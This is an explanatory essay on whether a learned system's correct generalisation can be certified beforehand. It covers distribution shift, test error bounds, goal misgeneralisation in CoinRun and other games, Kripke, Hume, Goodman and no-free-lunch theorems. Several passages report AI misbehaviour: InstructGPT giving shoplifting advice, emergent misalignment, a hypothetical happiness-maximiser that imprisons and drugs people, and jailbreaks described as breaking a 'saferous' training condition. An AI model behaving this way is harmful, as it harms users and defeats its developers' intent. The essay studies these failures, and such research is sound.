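# Whether correct generalisation can be certified in advance of observed outcomes

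## What it means to certify a learned system in advance

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A developer gathers cases whose right answers are already known, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers. People then use the model on other cases, which are usually the ones that matter. A hospital, for example, has the diagnoses of the patients in its archive and wants help with the next patient. Generalisation is how a learned system behaves on cases that were not in its training data. Certifying it in advance means stating what correct behaviour on those cases is, and giving sound grounds for expecting it, before the results come in. Whether this is possible depends partly on what counts as sound grounds and how early "in advance" has to be.

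### Rules, errors and tests

A system learns from training cases, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The labels come from the target function, the rule that gives the right output for every input, including inputs nobody has seen. The learning method has no access to that function. It searches a hypothesis class, the set of rules it can choose from, for one that fits the training cases, and usually many rules do. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of them over the others, which may be the design of the model, the search procedure or an explicit preference for simple rules.

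How good the chosen rule is depends on the cases it meets. Statisticians treat the source of the cases as a probability distribution D over pairs of an input x and a label y. The expected error of a rule h is then the probability that h is wrong on a fresh case from D:

err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) from D.

A rule's expected error always applies to a specified distribution, and the same rule can have an expected error of 1% on one source and 60% on another. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the calculation requires the true distribution (*Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA). Developers instead estimate it with a held-out test. They keep some labelled cases out of training, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this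 split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

The estimate is sound if the test cases are independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. Independence fails when cases are closely related. For example, a thousand frames from one video of one cat are closer to a single case than to a thousand. Independence can also fail when developers change a model because of its held-out score, which a post on a Google blog describes happening in machine-learning competitions. The model then depends on the held-out cases, and the score can keep rising while the true performance stays the same.

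New cases may also come from a different source than the training cases. Arjovsky (2019) gives an example in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. A program learns to translate from English to French on United Nations documents. Other United Nations documents come from the same source, but users' own messages, which have more colloquial phrasing and shorter sentences, are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a source other than the training distribution. Arjovsky calls the problem of generalising to OOD cases unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

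### Ways the source can change

Training cases come from the training distribution, and the cases the system handles in use come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Researchers classify shifts by which properties of the distribution stay the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given an input, P(y | x), does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

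Under label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, but the inputs typical of each answer, P(x | y), do not. Illness is the usual example, since diseases cause symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with some infection cough, and 10% of people without it. If one person in a hundred is infected, a coughing patient has about a 7% chance of having the infection. If an outbreak raises the share to one in five, that chance rises to about 67%. A model fitted before the outbreak now gives the wrong odds, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives pandemics as an example of label shift.

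The correct answer for the same input can also change, which researchers call concept shift. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a program that learned the name used in one state may be wrong in the next. In a more serious example from the medical survey, doctors after 2020 might label a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 when they would once have labelled it bacterial pneumonia. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, all applicants start wearing Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

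Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls names such as "covariate shift" "diagnostic language, not guarantees". Calling a change covariate shift assumes that the right answer for each input has stayed the same, which is hard to check in time. An engineer can detect a change in P(x) early by comparing the training inputs with new ones, without any labels. Detecting a change in P(y | x) requires the right answers, which are the outcomes not yet observed. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. In an extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" could swap while the pictures stayed the same, and inspecting the pictures would not reveal it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no method can be robust to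 arbitrary changes of this sort.

### The red pixel

A much smaller change can also cause errors. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a neural network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, which does extremely well on its training distribution. By accident, every training image has a red pixel in the top-left corner. The network then receives an image in which that pixel is yellow. It may have learned the rule "cat or dog", but it may equally have learned "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red".

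| Image | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

Both rules fit every training image, but they disagree on every image with a yellow pixel. More images from the same collection would not help, since a million pictures with red corners fit both rules as well as a hundred do, and a held-out test on that collection would give both the same score. Simplicity does not obviously favour either rule, since a neural network can represent both almost equally easily, as Aaronson and colleagues point out. They present the example as a modern form of Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle about induction, and answer it with a theorem about rules that depend on few features of the input.

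As Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, nobody seriously expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel. That confidence is probably justified, but it has to come from a belief about which rules networks tend to learn, or about which features of a picture are relevant to whether it shows a cat, because the training data and the test score fit both the ordinary rule and the one that swaps the labels.

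The change from red to yellow is an awkward covariate shift because the training distribution gave images with yellow corners zero probability. Dive into Deep Learning describes a less contrived case, in which a company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. This is an anecdote without names or figures, but the mechanism is the same as with the red pixel. The detector relied on a feature that never varied in training, and the held-out test could not expose this because its images came from the same engine.

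### Certificates and their strength

A certificate is a claim about future behaviour, together with its assumptions and the evidence available when somebody issues it. "The classifier is 99% accurate" is only a claim. A certificate for the same classifier might combine the claim that its expected error is at most 3% on images from a particular collection, the assumption that the 10,000 test images were independent draws from that collection, and the evidence that the classifier got 100 of them wrong. Because the certificate names the collection, a reader can see that it doesn't cover images with a yellow corner unless the collection has some.

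Aviation regulators work with something close to advance certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes assurance for artificial intelligence as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. Researchers on EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) looked for protocols that would give quantifiable guarantees on data unseen in training. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), current EASA guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component has to work. A preprint from a few months earlier, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), proposes a method for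 defining that domain because developers had no further guidance on how to do so.

Certification can miss a wrong rule if that definition leaves out a relevant condition. For example, an engineer who lists breed, pose and lighting as the conditions for the cat-and-dog classifier, but does not think of the corner pixel, can cover every condition on the list and still approve the reversing rule.

Some certificates are unconditional, meaning they rest on no assumption about the world or future cases. For example, we can certify unconditionally that the two rules in the table agree on every image with a red corner, because this follows from their definitions. But fitting the training images does not unconditionally certify that a rule gives the right answers on unseen images, because both rules fit them and one of the two is wrong on images with a yellow corner.

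A conditional certificate has the form "if A holds, so does the claim", and its value depends on whether somebody can check A. For example, one certificate might be that the two rules will give the same answers in use if every image in use has a red corner. A few lines of code can check each image's corner as it arrives. It would be far more useful to certify that the network will do as well with yellow corners as with red ones if it ignores the corner and nothing else in the pictures changes. But results on the original images give no evidence about whether the network ignores the corner, so somebody would have to alter the images or look inside the model to check.

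A probabilistic certificate can fail if the sample happens to be unrepresentative. The 3% figure above, for example, adds a margin of two percentage points to the measured error of 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, a test on 10,000 independent images has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing the expected error by that margin or more. This probability describes how often such a test would mislead over many repetitions, not how likely the next image is to be misclassified. The bound is also conditional on the test images being independent draws from one distribution, and it gives no guarantee if the images in use come from a different one.

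### Before which outcomes?

"In advance" can mean before any outcome at all. This excludes even the training labels, since each is an observed right answer, so a certificate can rest only on the learning method and on assumptions about the world. Some theorems meet this standard. A classical one, which Aaronson and colleagues restate, gives a number of training cases large enough that, with high probability, every rule in a suitably limited hypothesis class that fits them all has a small expected error. Anyone can calculate that number before collecting any cases. The theorem assumes that the right rule is in the class and that the training cases are independent draws from the distribution on which the rule will be used.

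More often, "in advance" means before any outcomes in use have been observed, but after labelled test results exist. Nearly everything a company or regulator could certify about a finished model is certified in advance only in this sense. A held-out test score is itself based on observed outcomes, since it comes from comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. Using the score as a forecast means extrapolating from those outcomes to cases that have none yet. How far that extrapolation holds is an open question, and Hardt lists poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world among the standing complaints about such tests.

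Zhao writes the difficulty as a separate term. Let P be the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution and R the expected error of a model f. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of moving from P to Q. A held-out test estimates R_P(f) and may do so very well. The textbook's authors once advised a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and a held-out test on the same samples would have confirmed it. The score would have been a fair estimate of R_P(f), and worthless to an older man who wanted to know whether he was ill.

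In the cats and dogs example, suppose that one image in ten in use has a yellow corner and that nothing else changes. Both rules have an expected error of zero on the training distribution and a perfect held-out score, however many images in use have yellow corners. The extra term Δ is also zero for the "cat or dog" rule. For the reversing rule it is 10%, and it would be 100% if every image had a yellow corner.

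## What makes a generalisation correct

The 10% error of the reversing rule rests on the assumption that a cat is still a cat when the corner pixel turns yellow. Nobody would dispute this assumption, but the training images do not establish it, so the right answer has to come from a standard outside the data. Anyone who hopes to certify a system in advance needs to know what that standard is and whether they can state it before seeing the system fail.

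### Criterion, judgement and certificate

The question "does it generalise correctly?" can conflate three tasks. Stating the criterion means saying what makes an answer right, including for cases nobody has tried. Judging a case means applying the criterion to one input and its output. Certifying means giving grounds for expecting every case in some range, or a known share of them, to meet the criterion.

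Someone may be able to state a criterion for correctness, judge whether an answer meets it, or certify that future answers will meet it, without being able to do the others. The criterion for perfect chess is exact, since a perfect player never turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Yet in many positions nobody can judge whether a given move meets it. Most people can tell whether a joke is funny, but few could write down a rule for it. A teacher marking long multiplication can state the criterion and judge every answer, but this does not certify that the pupil will get the next one right.

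### Four possible standards

The simplest standard is agreement with a target function that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a model takes today's measurements and outputs "rain" or "dry" for tomorrow. The developer can state the criterion today but has to wait a day to judge the prediction. Somebody still has to decide whether drizzle too light to register in the gauge counts as rain. If the model gives probabilities, somebody also has to decide how to score them, since one wet day does not make a 30% forecast wrong. But the developer can settle these conventions beforehand, and after that the weather determines the correct answer.

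Many tasks have no such fact to wait for, so developers write a specification, which can cover cases they never tried. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer works out expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value of the expression once all variables are known. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" The instruction is enough to show that this was a mistake, although none of the examples covered the case.

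InstructGPT, a language model discussed in the same paper, is a harder case for specifications. OpenAI trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Helpfulness and harmlessness called for different answers here, and OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model followed its training objective. A formal, mathematical specification would remove the ambiguity, but someone would still have to choose which answer it required.

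One natural standard for correct generalisation is what the designer intended. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, the behaviour the designers have in mind, from the design objective, their attempt to formalise it, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. If intention is the standard, a system generalises correctly when its revealed objective matches the ideal one. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for video calls, but the assistant keeps urging her to book a table. Its developers had no view about pandemics, but they presumably meant it to arrange meetings where she preferred, and that intention covers the new case. Their intention is less clear if she has a fever and still asks for a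 restaurant. They might say they never meant the assistant to help her infect her friends, or they might realise they had no intention about such cases.

One possible standard is what people would say once they knew the facts and had thought the case through. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) gives a test case, in which an AI system learns to make people happy and, in training, tells jokes and buys flowers. Once it is more capable, it shuts each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and keeps them full of opiates. Most people would reject this at once, but one commenter on the post found that it seemed to matter whether the prisoners really were happy, and people could reflect on that for a long time without agreeing. Soares thinks the long-run goal should be something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought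 for longer. He concedes that this would be harder for an AI system to represent than happiness, because people have written much less about what an ideal world would contain than about happy people. Nobody knows how to apply the standard to a difficult case without first doing the reflection.

### The coin in CoinRun

A system can go wrong even when the criterion is easy to state and each case is easy to judge. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens those that lead to reward. Their agents played CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The player starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else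 scored.

In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. In test levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

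Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in between 0% and 20% of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the error, and randomising more reduced it further. They compared the agents with a player that could not see the coin and would only run into it by accident. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the right-hand end missed the coin somewhat less often than such a player would, so the coin may have had a slight effect on its path.

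The 2% figure does not apply to every task. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent's goal was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese's position vary within a small region around that corner, the agent still relied on the corner to navigate. It stopped only when the region was quite large.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. Their standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right, then got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, so most of the agent's score was luck.

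The researchers then tested their company's own proprietary algorithm on one game. An agent explored 50 of the altered levels without receiving any reward, and the algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person only had to choose between two pictures, one typical of each goal. This was easy because the pictures showed the coin and the wall apart. After further training on the coin goal, the agent got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. The pictures also came from the altered levels, so the agent has to explore the new conditions before anyone can choose the goal.

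### A definition of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different reward. Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that applies to any learning system. It uses two notions:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if its developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt or training on a small amount of extra data.
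- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour as doing that task well, without any further tuning.

Goal misgeneralisation then occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to have desires. Its authors call their account of capability provisional.

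An agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order illustrates how goal misgeneralisation differs from other failures. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. The penalties were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent navigated well but followed its partner instead of the correct order.

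The definition takes the intended goal as given, from the function that scored the model in training. It therefore helps with judging behaviour that somebody has already observed, but it neither supplies a criterion for correct generalisation nor certifies anything. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one, only that both are possible. Correct feedback does not guarantee the intended goal either. In another of their games, agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters hit them, and could pick up shields, which protected them but earned no points. Agents trained on 25-step games, during which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in 200-step games after the monsters had gone, even though every reward in training had been correct. Training on 100-step games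 fixed the problem because those games included periods without monsters.

### Is "misgeneralisation" only a complaint?

If people only say "misgeneralisation" after a result they dislike, the word provides no standard that anyone could certify against. Soares makes a different objection that often appears alongside this one. He compares a system that pursues happiness by drugging people with one that never pursued happiness at all. In the second system, a mixture of unrelated goals, such as getting energy and memory, happened to produce kind behaviour in training, and the balance between them changed once the system became more capable. "Misgeneralisation" suggests that a system has a concept and stretches it wrongly, which he finds misleading for both systems, especially the second. Similarly, he argues that primates that invent condoms are not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness,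 because they were never pursuing that concept.

The charge about hindsight came up in the replies to a post. Steven Byrnes wrote that he uses "generalisation" neutrally, for whatever an agent does in situations other than those it was trained in, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view. At first he described a misgeneralisation as something that made the programmer unhappy. Another commenter objected that the word then suggests "some natural correct generalization" where there is only an outcome that somebody didn't like, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead. Byrnes answered with the example of an ordinary bug. A programmer who wants her software to do X, and sees it do Y, says that it did the wrong thing. She is comparing Y with a specification, a plan or an idea that she had before she ran the code. The objector accepted that this use of the word was not entirely wrong,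 but still thought it unhelpful.

The objector is right that the training data do not single out one continuation as the natural one. But calling a result wrong can still express more than dislike, as CoinRun shows. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, and Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin on purpose, knew beforehand what would count as success. A developer who had only ever seen levels with the coin on the right would probably not think to write "go to the coin even if it is somewhere else". But if asked before training whether the agent should go to the coin or to the right-hand end of the level, this developer would have said the coin without hesitation. The developer therefore already intended the agent to go to the coin, despite never having considered the question.

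Such questions are hard to list because they concern things that never vary in training. Shah and colleagues give the examples that there is no major world war and that clean water is cheap and fairly plentiful in developed countries. They say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation before deployment. The same distinction applies to emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow fault gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Hardly anyone thought to ask about this beforehand, but people could have said then that they did not want such answers.

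A simple test can keep hindsight out of the label. Before anyone runs the system, somebody describes a new case, and several people independently write down the right answer. If they agree, the standard existed before the result, and a later failure is more than an unwelcome outcome; it is an error. The coin case would pass this test easily. The request for advice on shoplifting might well fail it, since the raters seem to have disagreed. In that case the charge of hindsight has some force, and calling the answer a misgeneralisation would partly mean siding with some raters against others.

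### Kripke and the meaning of "plus"

This defence assumes that an intention can cover cases that its owner has never considered. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a famous argument against that assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

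x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus. If you meant quus, the answer that accords with your past meaning is 5. The sceptic grants you complete knowledge of your own mind and past behaviour, and challenges you to find any fact in all of this that makes it true that you meant addition. This differs from Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which is about what past observations allow us to predict.

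If you reply that you learned a general method for adding rather than a list of sums, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the method in the same way, because they too have a finite history of use. If you reply instead that you are disposed to answer 125, Kripke's sceptic points out that some numbers are too large for you to have any disposition to add them, and redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and dispositions concern what you would say, while meaning addition is supposed to determine what you ought to say.

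The sceptic concludes that there is no such thing as meaning one function rather than the other. *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that Kripke does not endorse the argument. In the book, he calls its most extreme conclusion "insane and intolerable". Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models, which learn words from a finite number of uses. It holds that learning from finite uses can explain why a model behaves correctly close to its training distribution, but cannot justify expecting a word to keep its meaning in cases arbitrarily far from it. That seems right, but the argument was originally about people, whose past use of words is also finite, so it cannot show on its own that a model is in a worse position than a person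 who learned the same words.

Certification does not require an answer to the sceptic. The encyclopedia entry *Rule Following* grants that the meaning of a word may not settle outlandish cases, but says that over a wide range of normal ones some uses are clearly correct and others are not. Engineers can test an adding circuit against ordinary addition because everyone who will rely on it agrees that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic's argument does rule out using a set of examples as the criterion of correctness. A course handout, *Meaning and Rule-Following*, imagines someone who has applied the word "bos" to all and only the cows they have met, and who then meets a purple cow for the first time. Their past use does not settle whether the word applies. A set of labelled photographs is also a record of past use, so a certificate that refers only to the photographs does not specify the correct label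 for a purple cow.

### Cases where nobody had an intention

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, which excluded those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". But the agent had been rewarded for finding yellow lines, and neither object is one. The 89% is evidence about the agent's inductive bias. To say which object it should have chosen, somebody has to decide whether colour or shape matters, and studying the gem more closely would not settle that.

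The decision can depend on what the maze is for. Shape probably matters more if the line stands for a trail that a robot should follow, while colour matters more if yellow marks hazardous waste. But somebody has to supply that purpose, and nobody did in the experiment.

People discover the correct answer when what they already want or have laid down, together with the facts, rules out every other answer. Someone adding 68 and 57 for the first time discovers the answer in this way, and the moved coin is a similar case. The woman who asks for video calls may also be discovering the correct answer, since she presumably wanted to stay healthy long before the pandemic made restaurants risky. People decide which answer is correct when everything they want and have laid down fits both answers, as with the gem and the red line. Someone who thinks for a week about whether the drugged prisoners are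 happy may be finding out what they have always valued, or may be forming a new value. Either way, nobody has a verdict to certify against until the week is over, so the distinction makes little practical difference to certification.

Many cases of this kind arise with language models. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that most training objectives make no sense outside the type of data they were defined for. "Predict the next word of this human-written text" has a right answer if a person wrote the text. When the model is composing a new reply, there is no next word to match, and whether the reply is good depends on what people want from it.

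Until somebody decides which generalisation is correct, a certificate can only cover what the system will do, for example that it will go for yellow objects or that it will stop and ask. Shah and colleagues discuss systems that track all the rules that fit the training data and defer to a person when those rules conflict. In the maze, "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" would conflict, so the agent would ask which object to go for. A system that asks whenever any rules conflict may ask far too often, while one that weighs the rules by their plausibility depends heavily on the weights its designers choose. Armstrong and colleagues tried a compromise in CoinRun, with an agent that pursued the average of its two candidate goals without asking anyone. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, about six percentage points fewer than the agent that had a human choose between the goals.

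## Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorems

Even if everyone agrees that the CoinRun agent ought to go to the coin, wherever it is, certifying the agent still requires grounds for expecting it to do so in new levels. All the observations come from levels that have already been run. Philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century whether observed cases can provide such grounds, and computer scientists began to prove theorems about the question in the 1990s.

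### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a book from 1748, asks why anyone expects the next loaf of bread to nourish them. Bread that looked like this has nourished people before, and they conclude that other bread that looks like this will do the same. Hume accepts that everybody draws this conclusion, but he wants to know what reasoning leads to it. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs his argument in numbered premises. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

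1. Every argument is either demonstrative, meaning that it proceeds by reasoning alone, as in mathematics, or probable, meaning that it relies on experience.
2. The inference from past bread to future bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what it would be a contradiction to deny.
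4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
5. Every argument from experience presupposes the uniformity principle, so using one to establish the principle would be circular.
6. Therefore no argument establishes the principle, and no reasoning leads from past bread to future bread.

Hume argues that nature could change without contradiction. He imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody expects this, but it is not contradictory. It is also not contradictory to suppose that a classifier that has correctly labelled a million cats will mislabel the next one.

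Induction's past success is evidence that it will keep working only if the future resembles the past, which is the principle in question. A defender might answer that the argument from past success follows an inductive rule but does not use the principle as a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* accordingly distinguishes premise-circularity from rule-circularity. But rule-circular arguments can support almost any rule. If someone always expects a run of results to end, and this method has failed repeatedly, their own rule gives them reason to expect it to succeed next time.

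Henderson describes another way round the argument, which is to aim for probability instead of certainty. Although we can imagine that the next loaf will be poisonous, there could still be a proof that it will probably be nourishing. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margin of error for a held-out test, is this type of result, since mathematicians prove it by reasoning alone and its conclusion is a probability. But it assumes that all the cases are independent draws from one source, which is itself a version of the uniformity principle.

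Hume argued that custom, or habit, leads people to expect what they have experienced before. Commentators still disagree about whether he thought these expectations were unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them. On either reading, claims about unobserved cases cannot be certified unconditionally from observed cases alone.

### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that assuming the future will resemble the past is not enough to make a prediction. He invented the word "grue", which we can define using any future date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does.

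Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. But if the first is true, emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and if the second is true, they will be blue. Both hypotheses extend a past pattern into the future, so the uniformity principle does not help us choose between them. The future would resemble the past in one respect if the new emeralds were green and in another if they were blue.

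Hume asks why we should expect the future to resemble the past at all, while Goodman asks in which respects we should expect it to. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that people choose the respects in which they expect the future to resemble the past before induction starts, and that induction cannot certify this choice. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) make the similar point that even if somebody assured us that inductive inference was justified, we would still not know how to do it.

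Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green". This describes what people do, but it relies on a record of past use, so it gives no independent reason to think that predictions using the familiar words will continue to be correct.

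The classifier that swaps cats and dogs when the corner pixel is not red follows a grue-like rule. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a similar rule for AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once the system is in use. Call a response "saferous" if E holds and the response is safe, or if E does not hold and the response is dangerous. A developer who trained a model only on safe responses also trained it only on saferous ones. Most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, can be seen as making such a condition fail. We have little reason to expect emeralds to be grue, because nothing we know about minerals would make their colour depend on a date, but we know much less about which conditions a neural network's behaviour depends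 on.

### Counting the rules that fit

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical form of these puzzles. They are so named because a learner that beats chance on some target functions must do worse than chance on others. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each of the k outputs is the value of exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

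In their example, the inputs and the outputs are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n and k are both 19. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Sixteen inputs remain, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the observations. If we fix f(0), 15 inputs remain free, which leaves 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) functions, whichever value we choose. Whatever the learner predicts, the prediction will be right for one in 19 of the functions that fit.

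Most people would guess that f(x) = x and that f(0) is therefore 0. But another rule fits just as well:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic modulo 19.

Arithmetic modulo 19 returns to 0 after 18, much as a clock starts again after 12. The product in brackets is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so g gives the observed values. When x is 0, the product is −352, which is equivalent to 9 modulo 19.

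| Input | 4 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 4 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| g(x) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The two rules disagree on all 16 unobserved inputs. The size of the hypothesis class is no reason to prefer f, because both rules belong to classes with 361 members: f is one of the straight lines of the form ax + b, and g is one of the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. f seems safer only when g is instead counted as one of the 130,321 cubic polynomials.

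Both classes can also pass a held-out test. If a learner sees only f(4) = 4 and f(8) = 8, exactly one rule in each class fits, f in one and g in the other, and both rules correctly predict that the output for 11 is 11. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the class containing g looks like cheating, because they built it from the three observations. That suspicion is fair, since passing a test is weak evidence for a class that was chosen using the test's answer. But someone who had preferred that class from the start would have passed the same test without using its answer, and the three observations would give them no reason to change their mind.

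None of this contradicts the margin of error for a held-out test, which holds for any target function if the test cases are independent. Suppose a separate coin toss had decided the correct label, "cat" or "dog", for each possible image. A classifier would almost never get 99% of 10,000 test images right, and if it did, it would still be right only about half the time on images outside the test. How likely a particular good score is to be misleading therefore depends partly on how plausible it was before the test that the labels were random. Hardly anyone finds that plausible, which is why good scores are convincing.

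### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same obstacle arises when a developer expects a simple rule to work on the next problem because simple rules have worked on thousands of earlier ones. Suppose each problem in a series eventually reveals a complete function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and the answer has been f(x) = x a thousand times in a row. Any of 19^19 functions could come next, and each does so in equally many of the possible continuations of the series.

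The proof assigns each possible function a unique number, so predicting the next function in a series means predicting the number at the next position. This is also a problem of learning a function from some of its values, so the first theorem applies. The past success of simple rules therefore can't guarantee that they will work next time, just as the fact that bread has usually nourished us can't guarantee that it will again.

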